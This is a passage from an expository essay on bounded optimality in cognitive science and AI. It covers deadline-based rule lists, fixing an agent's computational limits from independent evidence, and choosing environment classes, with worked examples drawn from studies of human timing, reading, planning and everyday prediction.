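If the observer may assume that the deadline always comes before 2 seconds, the claim rules out nothing. No rule finishes in time, so all 15 programs score 0 and all are optimal. A known deadline after 2 seconds does rule out some programs. Russell and Subramanian prove that running the best single rule that finishes in time is then optimal. For a deadline at 6 seconds, that rule is r2. The four longer lists that start with r2 tie with it, and the other ten programs score less.

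Lists of decision rules are more useful when deadlines vary. In Russell and Subramanian's simulation of a mail sorter, the machine could use 40 neural networks with different run times. At six letters a minute, the best list of networks, run in order, did about 7% better than the best single network, and its advantage grew as the letters' arrival times became more variable.

An observer may also be allowed to suppose that the machine lacks some of the rules. Then r1 is no longer ruled out, because it is optimal on a machine that has no other rule. If the density is also free and positive over the first 10 seconds, r1 was the only program ruled out, so now nothing is. In the other cases, some programs are still ruled out. With the density free over 20 seconds, r2r1r3 is never optimal, because any machine that can run it also has the rules for r2r3. With the uniform deadline over 10 seconds,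 r3r2, r1r3r2, r3r1r2 and r3r2r1 are still ruled out. Each scores 0.21, and a machine that has r2 can always score 0.25 by running r2 alone. To allow these four, the observer would have to suppose that the machine cannot run certain lists of rules even though it has every rule in them, as on the one-program machine.

Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, which compares a program on a faster machine with its rivals on the original one, has a similar effect. With the uniform deadline, a machine about 9% faster is enough for all seven programs that scored 0.21 to 0.25 to meet the standard. Only r1 fails at any machine speed, because it never gives an answer better than 0.2.

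They also show how to build a single program that meets this standard for any distribution of deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2, 4, 8 and so on. In this example, it does nothing, then runs r1, r1 again, and r3. On a machine four times faster, it reaches a quality of 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. Whenever the deadline comes, its answer is at least as good as that of any of the 15 programs on the original machine. A designer can use this program without knowing when deadlines will come, but allowing for a faster machine makes the label less informative to an observer.

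### A price on time

Some tasks have no deadline, but each second costs something, like keeping a taxi waiting. Suppose the cost is c per second. The machine runs its whole list, and the program's value is the quality of its best rule minus c times the total run time. If c is positive, a list of several rules always does worse than its best rule on its own, so the claim rules out all 12 longer programs whatever the cost. (If time is free, the 11 programs that include r3 tie.)

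The three single rules are worth

r1: 0.2 − 2c  r2: 0.5 − 5c  r3: 0.7 − 7c

r3 is best at any cost below 0.1 per second, and r1 is best at any cost above that. At exactly 0.1, all three tie at 0. So an observer who sees the agent run only r2 can call it bounded-optimal only by assuming a cost of exactly 0.1. Above 0.1, r1 is best only because it loses least. If the machine could also do nothing, as Russell and Subramanian allow elsewhere in the paper, doing nothing would be better.

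The reason r2 does so badly is that a mixture of the other two rules matches it. Running r1 40% of the time and r3 60% of the time gives an average quality of 0.5 and an average run time of 5 seconds, exactly the same as r2. Cheng and Börgers (2023), in *Dominance and Optimality*, call such an option *redundant*. For a finite set of options whose payoffs are linear in the unknown quantity, they prove that an option is the only best choice in some situation exactly when it is not redundant and no mixture of the others weakly dominates it. (A mixture weakly dominates an option if it is never worse and sometimes better.)

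Mixtures matter because comparing programs in pairs can fail to rule out a program that is never optimal. Suppose r2 had a quality of 0.49. It would beat r1 when the cost of time is low and r3 when it is high, so neither rule would dominate it. But the mixture would be better than r2 by 0.01 at every cost, so r2 would never be optimal. With a quality of 0.51, r2 would be the best choice for costs between about 0.095 and 0.103. In the deadline examples, comparing pairs was enough, because every program left after those comparisons was optimal for some distribution.

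### What an outside observer can tell apart

These are counts of programs, but an outside observer sees only answers and when they come. If the machine always waits for the deadline before acting, the observer can't distinguish programs with the same profile. Over the first 10 seconds there are five profiles. The uniform deadline rules out three of them, and a free density rules out only one. Over 20 seconds there are eight profiles, and a free density rules out four.

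We can learn slightly more from watching Russell and Subramanian's machine, because it also acts when it reaches the end of its list. If no deadline comes first, r2 answers after 5 seconds and r2r1 after 7, although the answers are equally good. But r2r3, r2r1r3 and r2r3r1 are all still running after 10 seconds with the same best answer, so we can't tell them apart from records of episodes shorter than that.

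Even the profile takes many observations to establish. One correctly sorted letter could have come from any of the rules, and deadlines that all fall at similar times reveal only part of the curve. An experimenter can reveal more of it by choosing when to interrupt the agent. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped language models between 10% and 90% of the way through their written reasoning on mathematics and programming problems, and made them answer. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of reasoning completed, much as in an anytime algorithm. But models interrupted early often continued reasoning inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times longer. A profile plotted against the moment of interruption would therefore place their answers earlier than they came.

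## Fix the machine from independent evidence

To call an agent bounded-optimal, an observer has to know what the agent's machine can run. If the only evidence about the machine is the behaviour in question, the observer can keep assuming a more limited machine until no other behaviour is possible on it. The evidence therefore has to come from something other than that behaviour.

This is a practical problem for resource-rational analysis. In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths describe how researchers assume a set of basic mental operations and a cost for each, then work out which procedure best trades accuracy against cost. If people behave differently, the researchers revise these assumptions. Lieder and Griffiths agree with several critics that identifying cognitive limits is a "critical bottleneck" for the method.

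One reason is that behaviour depends on the program as well as the machine. Someone who answers slowly may have a slow machine or a cautious program. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009), in *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, call this the architecture–strategy credit assignment problem. It arises even when people only have to say whether they heard a faint tone, because the number of tones they miss depends on both how noisy their hearing is and how sure they want to be before saying yes.

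### As few limits as possible

In 1990, the psychologist John Anderson proposed specifying an agent's goals and environment, assuming as little as possible about its computational limits, and deriving the best behaviour from that. Some limits, such as needing time to search a memory, apply to any physical agent and are fairly safe to assume. Assuming few limits gives the observer less room to tailor them to the data. The theory then rests mostly on facts about the world, which are easier to check than facts about the mind. For example, Anderson and Schooler argued that people forget things at about the rate those things stop being useful.

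Calling an agent bounded-optimal for a machine with few limits rules out much of its possible behaviour, because such a machine can perform almost perfectly and anything worse contradicts the claim. People often do much worse, so a researcher who won't add limits can keep the claim only by changing the assumed environment or goal.

Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014), in *Computational Rationality*, analyse a well-known experiment. People see four cards showing A, K, 7 and 2, each with a letter on one side and a digit on the other, and say which ones they need to turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". Only A and 2 can prove the rule false. In results from 1970, 4% of people chose those two cards, 46% chose A and 7, and 33% chose A alone.

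Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that choosing A and 7 is sensible if the goal is to learn as much as possible about a rule and the properties that rules mention are rare. Lewis and colleagues calculate the scores without assuming any limit on computation. When the goal is to gain information and each property occurs in 10% of objects, A and 7 scores 36.43 and A and 2 scores 30.29. When each occurs in 60%, A and 7 scores 46.34 and A and 2 scores 86.31. If the goal is just to check the rule on these four cards, A and 2 is the best choice in both cases.

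So one of the four combinations of goal and environment gives the popular answer. That is an achievement for a theory with no adjustable limits, but the theory predicts that everyone will choose A and 7. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the 4% may have had the other goal, and that people who turned only A may have cared more about time. With three utility functions for three answers, the account covers 83% of the participants but rules out far fewer results than it did with one.

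The calculation also depends on a list of the agent's alternatives, which somebody has to draw up even if the machine is unlimited. Lewis and colleagues consider seven of the 16 possible selections, and turning over all four cards is not among them. If there is no penalty for turning a card, turning all four should yield at least as much information as turning A and 7.

Starting with few limits helps test whether limits added later are needed. Lewis and colleagues recommend crediting a limit only if the analysis fails without it. If an unlimited machine already predicts the behaviour, the fact that a limited machine also predicts it is not evidence for the limit.

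### Limits measured on other data

Howes and colleagues took the machine's limits from data other than the behaviour they wanted to explain. They reanalysed four experiments that Schumacher and colleagues reported in 1999. In one, people heard a high or low tone and pressed a key to say which. A pattern appeared 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, and they pressed a key to say whether it contained a certain feature. They had to respond to the tone first. When the pattern came soon after the tone, people responded to it more slowly, but the delay was shorter than if they had done the two tasks one after the other.

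The experimenters paid people by a known formula. A correct pair of responses earned 100 points, minus one point for every 10 milliseconds taken. People lost 100 points for a wrong response or for two responses in the wrong order, and they earned a bonus for not letting their response to the tone slow down. They practised for thousands of trials with feedback on their scores, so we can reasonably treat the formula as their utility function and the experiment as their environment.

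A person who presses the second key very soon after the first will sometimes press them in the wrong order, because nobody's timing is exact. The best gap depends on how much that person's timing varies. As a simplified example, suppose that pressing both keys together in the right order would earn 40 points, and that each 10 milliseconds of intended gap costs one point. The actual gap varies around the intended gap, g, in a bell curve with standard deviation s. If Φ(g/s) is the probability of getting the order right, the expected score is

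Φ(g/s) · (40 − g/10) − 100 · (1 − Φ(g/s))

The best gap is about 108 milliseconds for someone whose timing has a standard deviation, s, of 50 milliseconds, and about 180 for someone twice as variable. If the steadier person also leaves 180 milliseconds, they lose about five points on every trial and are not bounded-optimal. But an observer who is free to choose s can find a value that makes any gap up to about 300 milliseconds optimal, so the claim that someone is bounded-optimal has content only if s is measured first.

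Howes and colleagues did this with a more detailed machine. They estimated how long each person's perception, decisions and movements took, and how much these times varied. For each person, they then simulated many ways of timing the second response, picked the one with the highest expected payoff, and compared its predictions with the remaining data. They adjusted neither the limits nor the strategy to match the behaviour they were explaining, so in that sense the model had no free parameters.

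Lewis and colleagues report that the model accounted for a mean of 89%, 84%, 77% and 85% of the variation in second response times (R²) in the four experiments. One experiment had enough variation between people to test individual predictions, and models built from each person's own timings accounted for a significant part of that variation. This is better evidence than the averages, because a general tendency to be careful wouldn't predict which people leave longer gaps.

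A measurement from another task, or from an easier part of the same task, also reflects a strategy. Someone who responds cautiously to single tones, for example, will seem to have a slower machine than they do. The method works best when the measuring task leaves little choice of strategy. For this reason, the cognitive scientist Allen Newell advised studying responses that take no more than about a second, but Howes and colleagues think he underestimated how much strategy varies even in these responses.

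Lewis and colleagues also describe a reading experiment in which most of the limits came from earlier research. People looked at six strings of four letters and pressed a button to say whether all of them were words. Three payment schemes put different weights on speed and accuracy. In the model, the eyes collect noisy evidence about one string at a time. They move on when the evidence reaches one threshold, and the person presses a button when it reaches another. A program in this model is a pair of thresholds. Earlier work supplied the time it takes to plan and make an eye movement, to get a signal from the eye to the brain, and to press a button. The researchers left open only the amount of noise in the evidence.

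As the model predicted, people looked longer at each word when the payment favoured accuracy, even though the payment depended only on the button press. They also spent less time on common words, which the model had predicted too. When the researchers removed the delays from the machine and recalculated the best thresholds, the predictions got worse, even though they chose the best noise level for each version separately. This is a fair way to test a limit because every version could be fitted to the data with the same freedom.

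### Borrowing an architecture

Researchers can also take the whole machine from a published *cognitive architecture*, a theory of the mind's fixed mechanisms that is detailed enough to run on a computer. The psychologist Cvetomir Dimov recommends this in a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths. Dimov argues that any experiment involves several mental processes at once, so it is hard to measure the limits of one process without a model of the others. The leading candidate is ACT-R, which can account for behaviour in hundreds of tasks, including driving and language learning. Dimov adds that ACT-R is far from complete and has no theory of emotion or touch.

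An observer who borrows an architecture can't easily tailor it to one experiment, since a change might make it fit many others worse. But architectures differ in how many responses they can select at once. ACT-R can select only one, while EPIC can select several. In earlier experiments like Schumacher's, a slow second response had looked like evidence of a one-at-a-time bottleneck, but in 1997 EPIC's creators, Meyer and Kieras, reproduced the delay in models without a bottleneck. In those models, people deliberately hold back the second response to avoid responding in the wrong order.

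Meyer and Kieras thought making the second task harder could settle the matter. If a bottleneck causes the whole delay, a harder second task should slow people by the same amount however soon the pattern follows the tone. If people are holding back a response they have already chosen, some of the extra work fits into the waiting time, so difficulty should matter less when the pattern comes early, as it did in Schumacher's experiments. Byrne and Anderson showed in 2001 that ACT-R could reproduce this result as well, with R² values of 0.92 to 0.99 and typical errors of 10 to 19 milliseconds.

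These fits are excellent, but the modellers had chosen the strategies themselves. Howes and colleagues argue that without a reason for the choice, nobody can tell whether the architecture predicts the result or could have fitted almost any other. They propose computing the best strategy for each architecture. As Lewis and colleagues put it, "the data to be explained play no role in the optimal program derivation." This is a good defence against the charge that optimality lets a theorist explain anything, because the theorist isn't free to choose the program. But the machine, environments and utility function still need evidence of their own, because assuming optimality doesn't restrict them.

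When Howes and colleagues computed the best strategies, both kinds of machine slowed down on the second response, so we can't tell from the slowing which kind people have. The one-at-a-time machine predicted the response times more accurately. But Howes and colleagues consider the experiments much weaker evidence for a bottleneck in choosing responses than for one in preparing two movements of the same kind.

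Both machines were simplified versions of the published architectures, and the researchers searched only some of the programs that each could run. This is hard to avoid, because an architecture such as ACT-R can run an enormous number of programs. The winning program was therefore the best of those considered. If a better one exists outside that set, the winner is not bounded-optimal on the full architecture.

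Kieras and Meyer suggested a more modest test, called bracketing, that does not require finding the best program. The modeller works out the fastest possible strategy and the slowest reasonable one, then checks whether people's speed falls between the two. If people are faster than the fastest strategy, the theory of the machine is wrong. If their speed falls within the range, the theory may be right, but the test gives little evidence about whether they are using the machine well.

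### Energy, and limits that change

Physiology offers evidence about the brain that doesn't depend on a theory of the task. Jordan Theriault and colleagues, also commenting on Lieder and Griffiths, argue that the brain's main function is to regulate the body's resources. They would like researchers to compare mental processes in a common unit, ideally a measurable one such as the energy that nerve signals use. An observer then couldn't set separate penalties for memory and attention just to fit the data.

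But it isn't clear that energy is what limits thinking. Musslick and Masís, in *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality*, point out that theories of this kind have been strongly criticised and that meta-analyses have failed to support them. A shortage of energy or neurons also doesn't easily explain why people recognise faces without effort but struggle with two-digit arithmetic, or why they can't follow two conversations at once with billions of neurons working in parallel.

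Musslick and Masís suggest that some limits come from using the same circuits for different tasks. Two conversations interfere, for example, because both need the same language circuits. A brain with a separate language area for each ear could follow both, but it would probably learn language more slowly, since sharing what is learned can speed up learning. If so, the limit comes from a good solution to the earlier problem of learning language. We can treat the shared circuits as part of the machine when judging how well an adult listens, but separate circuits are one of the alternatives when judging how well the brain develops.

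Agents can also change their own limits. With practice, people can learn to do two tasks together, or to group items so that they can hold more in memory, with some loss of precision. Musslick and Masís write this as

B(t+1) = L(c(t), B(t), E)

where B(t) stands for the agent's limits at time t, c(t) for the mental operations it carries out, E for its environments, and L for the effect of learning. An agent may then do worse today in order to have better limits tomorrow. In one study they cite, rats gave up immediate rewards to learn faster.

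A pianist's limits change over a year of practice, which is a serious problem for anyone who measures them once and treats them as permanent. If the limits were fixed, an hour of scales would look like a poor use of time. The definition of bounded optimality can handle this change because a program can include learning. The observer can treat whatever stays the same throughout the year as the machine, and everything the pianist learns as part of the program's changing state. The claim that the pianist is bounded-optimal then has to cover the whole year's performance, and the skill measured at the start no longer counts as one of the machine's limits.

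### Building part of the machine

Experimenters can impose some of the limits themselves. In four experiments on planning, people had to look ahead by clicking with a computer mouse. In the first, they chose a route of three moves through a web of locations, each hiding a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Clicking on a location revealed its value but caused a three-second delay. People could click only on locations next to the start or next to one they had already revealed. The experimenters therefore knew which operations were available and could record each one people used.

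The optimal program maximises the expected points minus a penalty for each click. The experimenters had to estimate this penalty from each person's clicks, along with parameters for random errors. (Not knowing the penalty for thinking raises separate problems.) They compared the optimal program with 48 models that combined familiar search methods with various shortcuts and had three to nine parameters each. They fitted every model to part of the data and scored it on the rest, to keep the more flexible models from scoring best just by fitting noise.

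People earned 0.92 points less per trial than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than they would have by clicking at random. The optimal model best predicted the clicks of 45 people. For another 41, the best predictor was a version of best-first search, which always looks further along the route that seems best so far. Best-first search is close to optimal in this task, so the result is weak evidence about which program people were using.

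The later experiments separated the models more clearly. When the large gains and losses were all at the beginning or all at the end of the paths, people changed how they searched, and the optimal model predicted their clicks best. When large values could be anywhere, best-first search with a stopping rule predicted them better. In the third experiment, people could click on any location. When the spread of values was the same at every distance, they still explored outwards from the start, step by step, for 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% for the optimal program. Adding a fitted preference for searching forwards greatly improved the predictions. In the fourth experiment, people planned a road trip by looking up hotel prices, and the optimal model predicted their searches best only when it included this preference.

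People may well find it hard to plan in any other order, but the evidence for that limit came from the same clicks the model was meant to explain. This part of the machine was therefore no longer fixed from independent evidence.

| Behaviour | Where the machine's limits came from | Programs compared | Fitted to the behaviour itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering two responses | Each person's timings on other data, and simplified architectures | Ways of timing the second response | Nothing |
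| Reading strings of letters | Earlier research on eye movements and reactions | Pairs of thresholds | One noise level |
| Choosing cards | No limits assumed | Seven selections of cards | No numbers, but the theorists knew the results when they chose the goal and the environment |
| Planning a route | Clicks and delays built into the task | Rules for where to click and when to stop | A cost per click, error parameters and, later, a preference for searching forwards |

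### What may count as a limit

Researchers can check a particular limit against independent evidence, but they still have a lot of freedom if they may choose a new kind of limit for every task. The psychologists Bates, Sims and Jacobs, in another commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, complain of "a lack of constraints on what counts as a constraint". Studies of decisions assume that people save time, studies of reasoning assume that they keep down the number of variables, and studies of language assume that they save effort in communicating. Bates and colleagues worry that this leads to overfitting and "just-so" theorizing.

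They propose using one kind of limit everywhere, the capacity to carry information. Remembering a picture, for example, is like sending a message to your future self. The capacity of your memory is the mutual information between what went in and what comes out, which is roughly how well you can reconstruct the input from the output. With high capacity you can recall fine details, but with low capacity you may recall only that the picture showed a boy eating an apple. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to design data compression, gives the best possible performance at each capacity.

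Lieder and Griffiths welcome this as a common language for limits on what the mind can represent. But they reply that other limits concern how much computing the mind can do with a representation, and that a shortage of time is different from a small memory. For instance, I. J. Good's problem of how long to deliberate would remain even for someone with a perfect memory. They also say their method does not leave theorists free to invent limits, because it requires assumed limits to be "empirically grounded or empirically tested".

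The "or" in that requirement matters because a limit supported by other evidence narrows the claim before anyone looks at the behaviour, whereas one that has only passed a test on that behaviour may have been chosen because it passed. Howes, Lewis and Singh describe a failed prediction as an opportunity to revise the theory of the limits. That is reasonable in a search for limits, but it does not by itself support a claim that the agent is optimal. Similarly, Dimov suggests that researchers assume optimality and work out which limits would make people's observed procedures optimal. This could be a good way to find limits, but researchers who use it can't then cite the fit as evidence of optimality.

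The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus object more broadly that the claim of bounded optimality is meaningless if the limits can be anything about the brain's architecture. That architecture constrains whatever the brain does. They think that even specific limits on memory or computing power explain very little about what people find easy. People can recognise hundreds of faces from high school decades later, but they forget a ten-digit passport number, or where they parked three hours ago. It is also hard to describe dying while taking a selfie as a good trade-off between effort and accuracy.

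Lieder and Griffiths reply that a bounded-optimal mind does well on average over the situations to which it is adapted, so a few serious mistakes do not refute the claim. Human memory may be tuned to problems that mattered in evolution, such as finding one's way and dealing with other people, and so be worse at storing ten-digit numbers. They also say that they use optimality to search for mental mechanisms, not to prove people rational, and they accept the commentator Rahnev's point that the successes of this approach can show only that assuming optimality is useful.

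Isolated mistakes prove little about average performance. But the reply about memory relies on assumptions about the environment rather than the machine, so it works only if there is separate evidence about the problems our ancestors faced.

Davis and Marcus also give a better example, mnemonic tricks such as the method of loci, in which people remember items by imagining them in familiar places. Someone who learns this method can remember far more with the same brain, which suggests the brain could have run a better program for memorising lists all along. A defender of bounded optimality has to show that the trick is not worth the practice or that it makes something else worse. Researchers could investigate either claim.

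### Known hardware, uncertain alternatives

With artificial systems, much less about the machine is in doubt. Musslick and Masís note that their limits come from resources with definable capacity, such as memory and processing speed. An engineer can look these up but still has to specify which programs count as alternatives, because the hardware doesn't determine that.

A neural network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. There are several ways to draw the line between machine and program in such a network.

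| Held fixed as the machine | Alternatives | What "bounded-optimal" then means |
|---|---|---|
| The computer | Any software that it can run | No software would do better on this computer |
| The computer and the network's design | The same network with other weights | No other weights would do better in this design |
| The computer, the design and the weights | Other instructions, or more or less time to reason | No other way of using this network would do better |
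| All of these, including the instructions and reasoning time | None | Nothing, since there is only one program |

The same network could easily meet the third standard and fail the first two. The claim can therefore still be vacuous when an observer knows every detail of the hardware and the weights. If the observer counts all of those details as part of the machine, the machine can run only one program.

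The second standard is probably the natural one for judging the result of training. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so nobody can try them all to show that one is best. Ruling a setting out is much easier. If another team trains the same design to a higher average score on the same environments, the first network wasn't bounded-optimal. This holds even if the original training procedure could never have found the better weights. Excluding them for that reason would change the set of alternatives again, and if the only weights that count are those that one particular training run produced, there is nothing left to compare them with.

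### Allowing for a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian's looser standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*, reduces the need to know the machine's exact speed. Let kM be a machine that is k times faster than M but otherwise the same. A program l meets the standard on M if there are numbers k and N such that, for every problem size n above N and every program l′ that M can run,

V(l, kM, **E**, n) ≥ V(l′, M, **E**, n)

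where V is now a program's value on problems of size n. The same speed-up has to be enough for all sufficiently large problems.

For example, suppose an agent has to sort lists, with deadlines that the fastest program can only just meet. A program that always takes 50 times as long meets the looser standard, because a machine 50 times faster would let it meet every deadline. A program that takes n/20 times as long on a list of n items does not meet the standard, because no fixed speed-up is enough for every list.

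An observer who overestimates the machine's speed can still be right that a program meets the standard, because a program that meets it on one machine also meets it on a machine half as fast, with k doubled. Underestimating the speed can make that conclusion wrong. If a machine is too slow for any program to achieve anything, a program that does nothing meets the standard, but it may not meet it on a faster machine where other programs succeed.

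The standard is useful to a designer because a mathematical proof can cover problems of every size, but an observer can test only finitely many problems. On lists of up to 1,000 items, the program that takes n/20 times as long as the best is never more than 50 times slower, so it stays within the same allowance as the program that meets the standard. More generally, however badly an agent does on the problems anyone has tried, N may be larger than all of them. No finite set of observations can therefore refute the claim that an agent meets the standard, unless the claim includes values for k and N. For example, a single list of 2,000 items could refute the claim that a 50-fold speed-up is enough for every list longer than 1,000 items.

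## Fix the environments and the goal

The environments and the utility function need independent evidence as much as the machine does. Environments are often easier to examine than minds, since anyone can look up how long people live or how much films earn. Deciding which environments should count is harder.

### One film, four environment classes

Suppose a film has taken $40 million so far, and you have to guess its final total. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked students questions like this and compared their answers with those of an ideal guesser. The ideal guesser starts from a *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible total before any evidence, and updates it by Bayes's rule.

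Film takings roughly follow a power law, in which the probability of a total x is proportional to x^(−γ). Most films earn little and a few earn fortunes. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assume that you are equally likely to hear about a film at any point on the way to its total, so the likelihood of hearing the figure t is 1/x for any total x of at least t. Multiplying this by the prior and rescaling gives

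p(x | t) = γ · t^γ / x^(γ+1), for x ≥ t

The probability that the total exceeds some guess m is then (t/m)^γ. The ideal guess is the median, where this probability is one half:

m = 2^(1/γ) · t

For the power law that best fits real films, the multiplier is about 1.5, so the best guess is $60 million.

The same rule gives absurd predictions for lifespans. Griffiths and Tenenbaum point out that it predicts a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather will live to 112. Lifespans follow a bell curve with a mean of about 75 years and a standard deviation of about 16. On those figures, the best guess for the grandfather is about 85, and his chance of living past 112 is under 2%. An agent that always adds half is therefore optimal if its environments are films, but very poor if they are people's lives.

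Even the film question has several candidates for the environment class. One is the laboratory task, which an experimenter can describe exactly. But this questionnaire did not reward accuracy, so within the task every answer was equally good. Another candidate is the agent's everyday surroundings, which here means real films.

Humans evolved in environments without films, so evolution could only have shaped some general ability to learn how quantities vary. To judge that ability, we would need a list of the quantities that mattered to our ancestors. The commentator Rahnev objects that nobody can fully specify those environments. *The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, describes six processes that can fit behaviour to its environment: thinking, learning, development, market selection, cultural evolution and genetic evolution. They work over periods from seconds to millions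 of years, and each responds to different environments.

The remaining candidate is a general prior that ignores the subject matter. It might favour environments with short descriptions, although Leike and Hutter show how much then depends on the description language. For durations and amounts, a common prior is proportional to 1/x, which gives every order of magnitude equal weight. This is the power law with γ = 1, so the best guess is always double the current figure.

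| Environment class | Best guess for a film that has taken $40 million |
|---|---|
| The questionnaire, with no reward for accuracy | Any answer |
| Real films | $60 million |
| The surroundings in which humans evolved | Unknown without a list of other quantities |
| A general prior proportional to 1/x | $80 million |

The right class of environments depends on what the claim is for. Assessing how well an agent copes now requires its present environments, but explaining its behaviour by saying it is optimal requires the environments in which learning, evolution or training produced that behaviour.

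### Why some environments have to count for more

The *no-free-lunch theorems*, a family of results about learning and search, show why an observer can't avoid this choice by giving every possible environment equal weight.

Suppose a program has to predict each day whether it will rain, and it learns the answer before the next prediction. Over ten days, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible sequences of wet and dry days. If all of them are equally likely, half of the sequences that match the weather so far have rain the next day, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. A program that predicts the same weather as yesterday averages five correct predictions out of ten, and so does one that predicts the opposite of yesterday's weather. Every program that makes a prediction each day has this same average, so they are all optimal.

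The tie disappears as soon as some sequences are more likely than others. If each day has a 90% chance of repeating the previous day's weather, the program that predicts yesterday's weather is right 90% of the time after the first day, and the program that predicts the opposite is right 10% of the time. But any such advantage depends on an assumption about the weather. Bhui and colleagues make the general point that for every assumption an algorithm relies on, there is an environment in which that assumption is misleading.

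Equal weighting describes a very strange world, in which the past is never evidence about the future. The theorems would mean that no learning method is really better than any other, as people sometimes conclude, only if our world were like that. They leave open whether one program could do best over a broad class of environments that have some regularity, and they don't specify which regularities an observer should assume.

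Even with equal weighting, some programs are not optimal. Programs tie in the weather example because each prediction is right in as many sequences as its opposite. A program that is still calculating when the day ends gets no points in any sequence, so calling an agent bounded-optimal still rules that program out.

### Lifespans, films and pharaohs

Griffiths and Tenenbaum specified the environments by taking their distributions from public data, including 5,302 films, 1,000 poems, 619 baking times for cakes and the reigns of 126 pharaohs. They then asked two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, about nine kinds of quantity. Each student answered one question on each of five kinds.

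Griffiths and Tenenbaum found that students' judgments were indistinguishable from the ideal ones for lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths and the terms of US representatives. Their judgments were also close to ideal for cake baking times, which follow no simple curve. The researchers did not adjust any numbers to fit these answers. The students multiplied for film takings but stayed near the average for most lifespans, so they were not using a fixed rule such as "always add half" or "always double".

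The other three cases were less straightforward. The researchers dropped the marriage question because 52% of the students said the marriage would last forever. They had no agreed distribution for telephone waiting times, so they chose the one that best fitted the answers, a power law with γ = 2.43. This means people expected the total wait to be about a third longer than the wait so far. The result may show what people believe about queues, but it can't also be evidence that they predict queues well.

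Students' predictions of how long pharaohs would reign were too high. Reigns roughly follow an Erlang distribution, for which the best prediction adds a constant, β · ln 2, to the time the pharaoh has already ruled. The real reigns give a β of about 9.34 and a constant of about 6.5 years. When the researchers asked 35 undergraduates how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years, which implies a β of 17.9 and a constant of about 12.4 years. With that β, the model closely matched the students' predictions.

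The revised claim is that people reason well from a false belief about Egypt. The researchers measured that belief with a separate question, so the claim could have turned out wrong. But it differs from the original claim about films, and an observer who switches to it only when the original fails has two chances to be right.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, accept that optimal behaviour is undefined until someone specifies the problem, and that a Bayesian model's content therefore consists of claims about that problem. They say that such models rarely aim to show that people are optimal, and that those that do need strongly constrained assumptions, such as the measured distributions in the 2006 study.

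### Two remembered cases

We can learn little about the machine from a well-measured environment. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed in 2008 that people with very little knowledge could have produced the same group results, as Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish recount in *The Wisdom of Individuals* (2009).

In their MinK model, each person remembers only a few cases, usually two. When asked about a 50-year-old, someone who remembers people dying at 40 and 80 ignores the 40 and answers 80. If several remembered cases are high enough, the person gives the smallest of those. If none is, the person adds a fixed percentage to the figure in the question. Different people remember different cases, so a large group's memories cover the whole distribution even though each member knows hardly any of it. MinK fitted the group data even more closely than the ideal guesser did.

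The original experiment couldn't distinguish between the two accounts because each student answered only one question about each quantity. Lewandowsky and colleagues therefore asked 35 people a chain of 20 questions about each of eight quantities. After the first question, the computer picked each new figure at random between zero and the person's previous answer. For example, someone who predicted that a man would live to 70 might next have to predict the lifespan of a 31-year-old man.

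MinK predicts that people will get stuck on one answer. A person who remembers deaths at 70 and 89 will sooner or later answer 70. Every later question is then about someone no older than 70, so the answer never changes. In simulations with two remembered cases, 94% to 100% of chains had settled on one answer after ten questions for five of the quantities, and 77% had for film takings. If people instead know the whole distribution and choose each answer at random according to its probability given the evidence, their answers over a long chain will have the same distribution as the prior.

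Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the answers with the real distributions for six quantities. The Bayesian model predicted the spread of answers better than MinK for four of them, sometimes by a wide margin. For pharaohs' reigns, its typical error was 3.3 years, against 16.9 for MinK with two cases. MinK was slightly better for poems and lifespans. This is good evidence against people relying on the same two cases throughout. They might still recall a different handful each time, although they would need more cases in memory to do so.

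The successful model also makes people look less than optimal. The ideal guesser in the 2006 study always gives the median, whereas the one in the 2009 study picks its answer at random. For the $40 million film, if the fitted power law is right, the median misses the true total by about $48 million on average, and a random pick by about $80 million. Both figures are large because a few films earn enormous sums. Picking at random might be the best a limited machine can do, if finding the median takes too much computation. But the measured distributions can't support that claim, because it is about the machine.

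### Which tasks, and which priors?

Marcus and Davis (2013) argue that researchers who find optimal behaviour may be selecting tasks on which people happen to do well. For instance, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum found that people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall about as well as someone who knows Newtonian physics but sees the blocks' positions imprecisely. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which involves the same physical principles. The model predicted that people would always get the answer right, but children and many adults make mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring how far they are from the pivot.

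A bounded-optimal program may do badly at beams, since only its average performance over the environment class matters. But anyone who explains people's failures at beams this way must include both beams and towers in the class, with evidence of how often people face each. An observer who tests only towers can claim at most that people are optimal at towers.

Marcus and Davis also say that the choice of prior can create a good fit. They re-examined the poem question, in which people guess a poem's length from the line number of a friend's favourite line. Griffiths and Tenenbaum had measured how long poems are, but they assumed that a favourite line could be anywhere in the poem. In an online collection of favourite passages, most were first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common as first. If favourites were always first or last lines, a favourite line numbered 12 could only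 be the end of a 12-line poem, so the ideal guess would be 12, well below what people said.

Films raise a similar problem, because they earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* earned $158 million in its first three days and $533 million in total, so nobody heard that it had earned $10 million. At any moment, most films in cinemas have already earned most of what they will ever earn. On this view, the best guess for the $40 million film is well below $60 million, and people's answers were too high.

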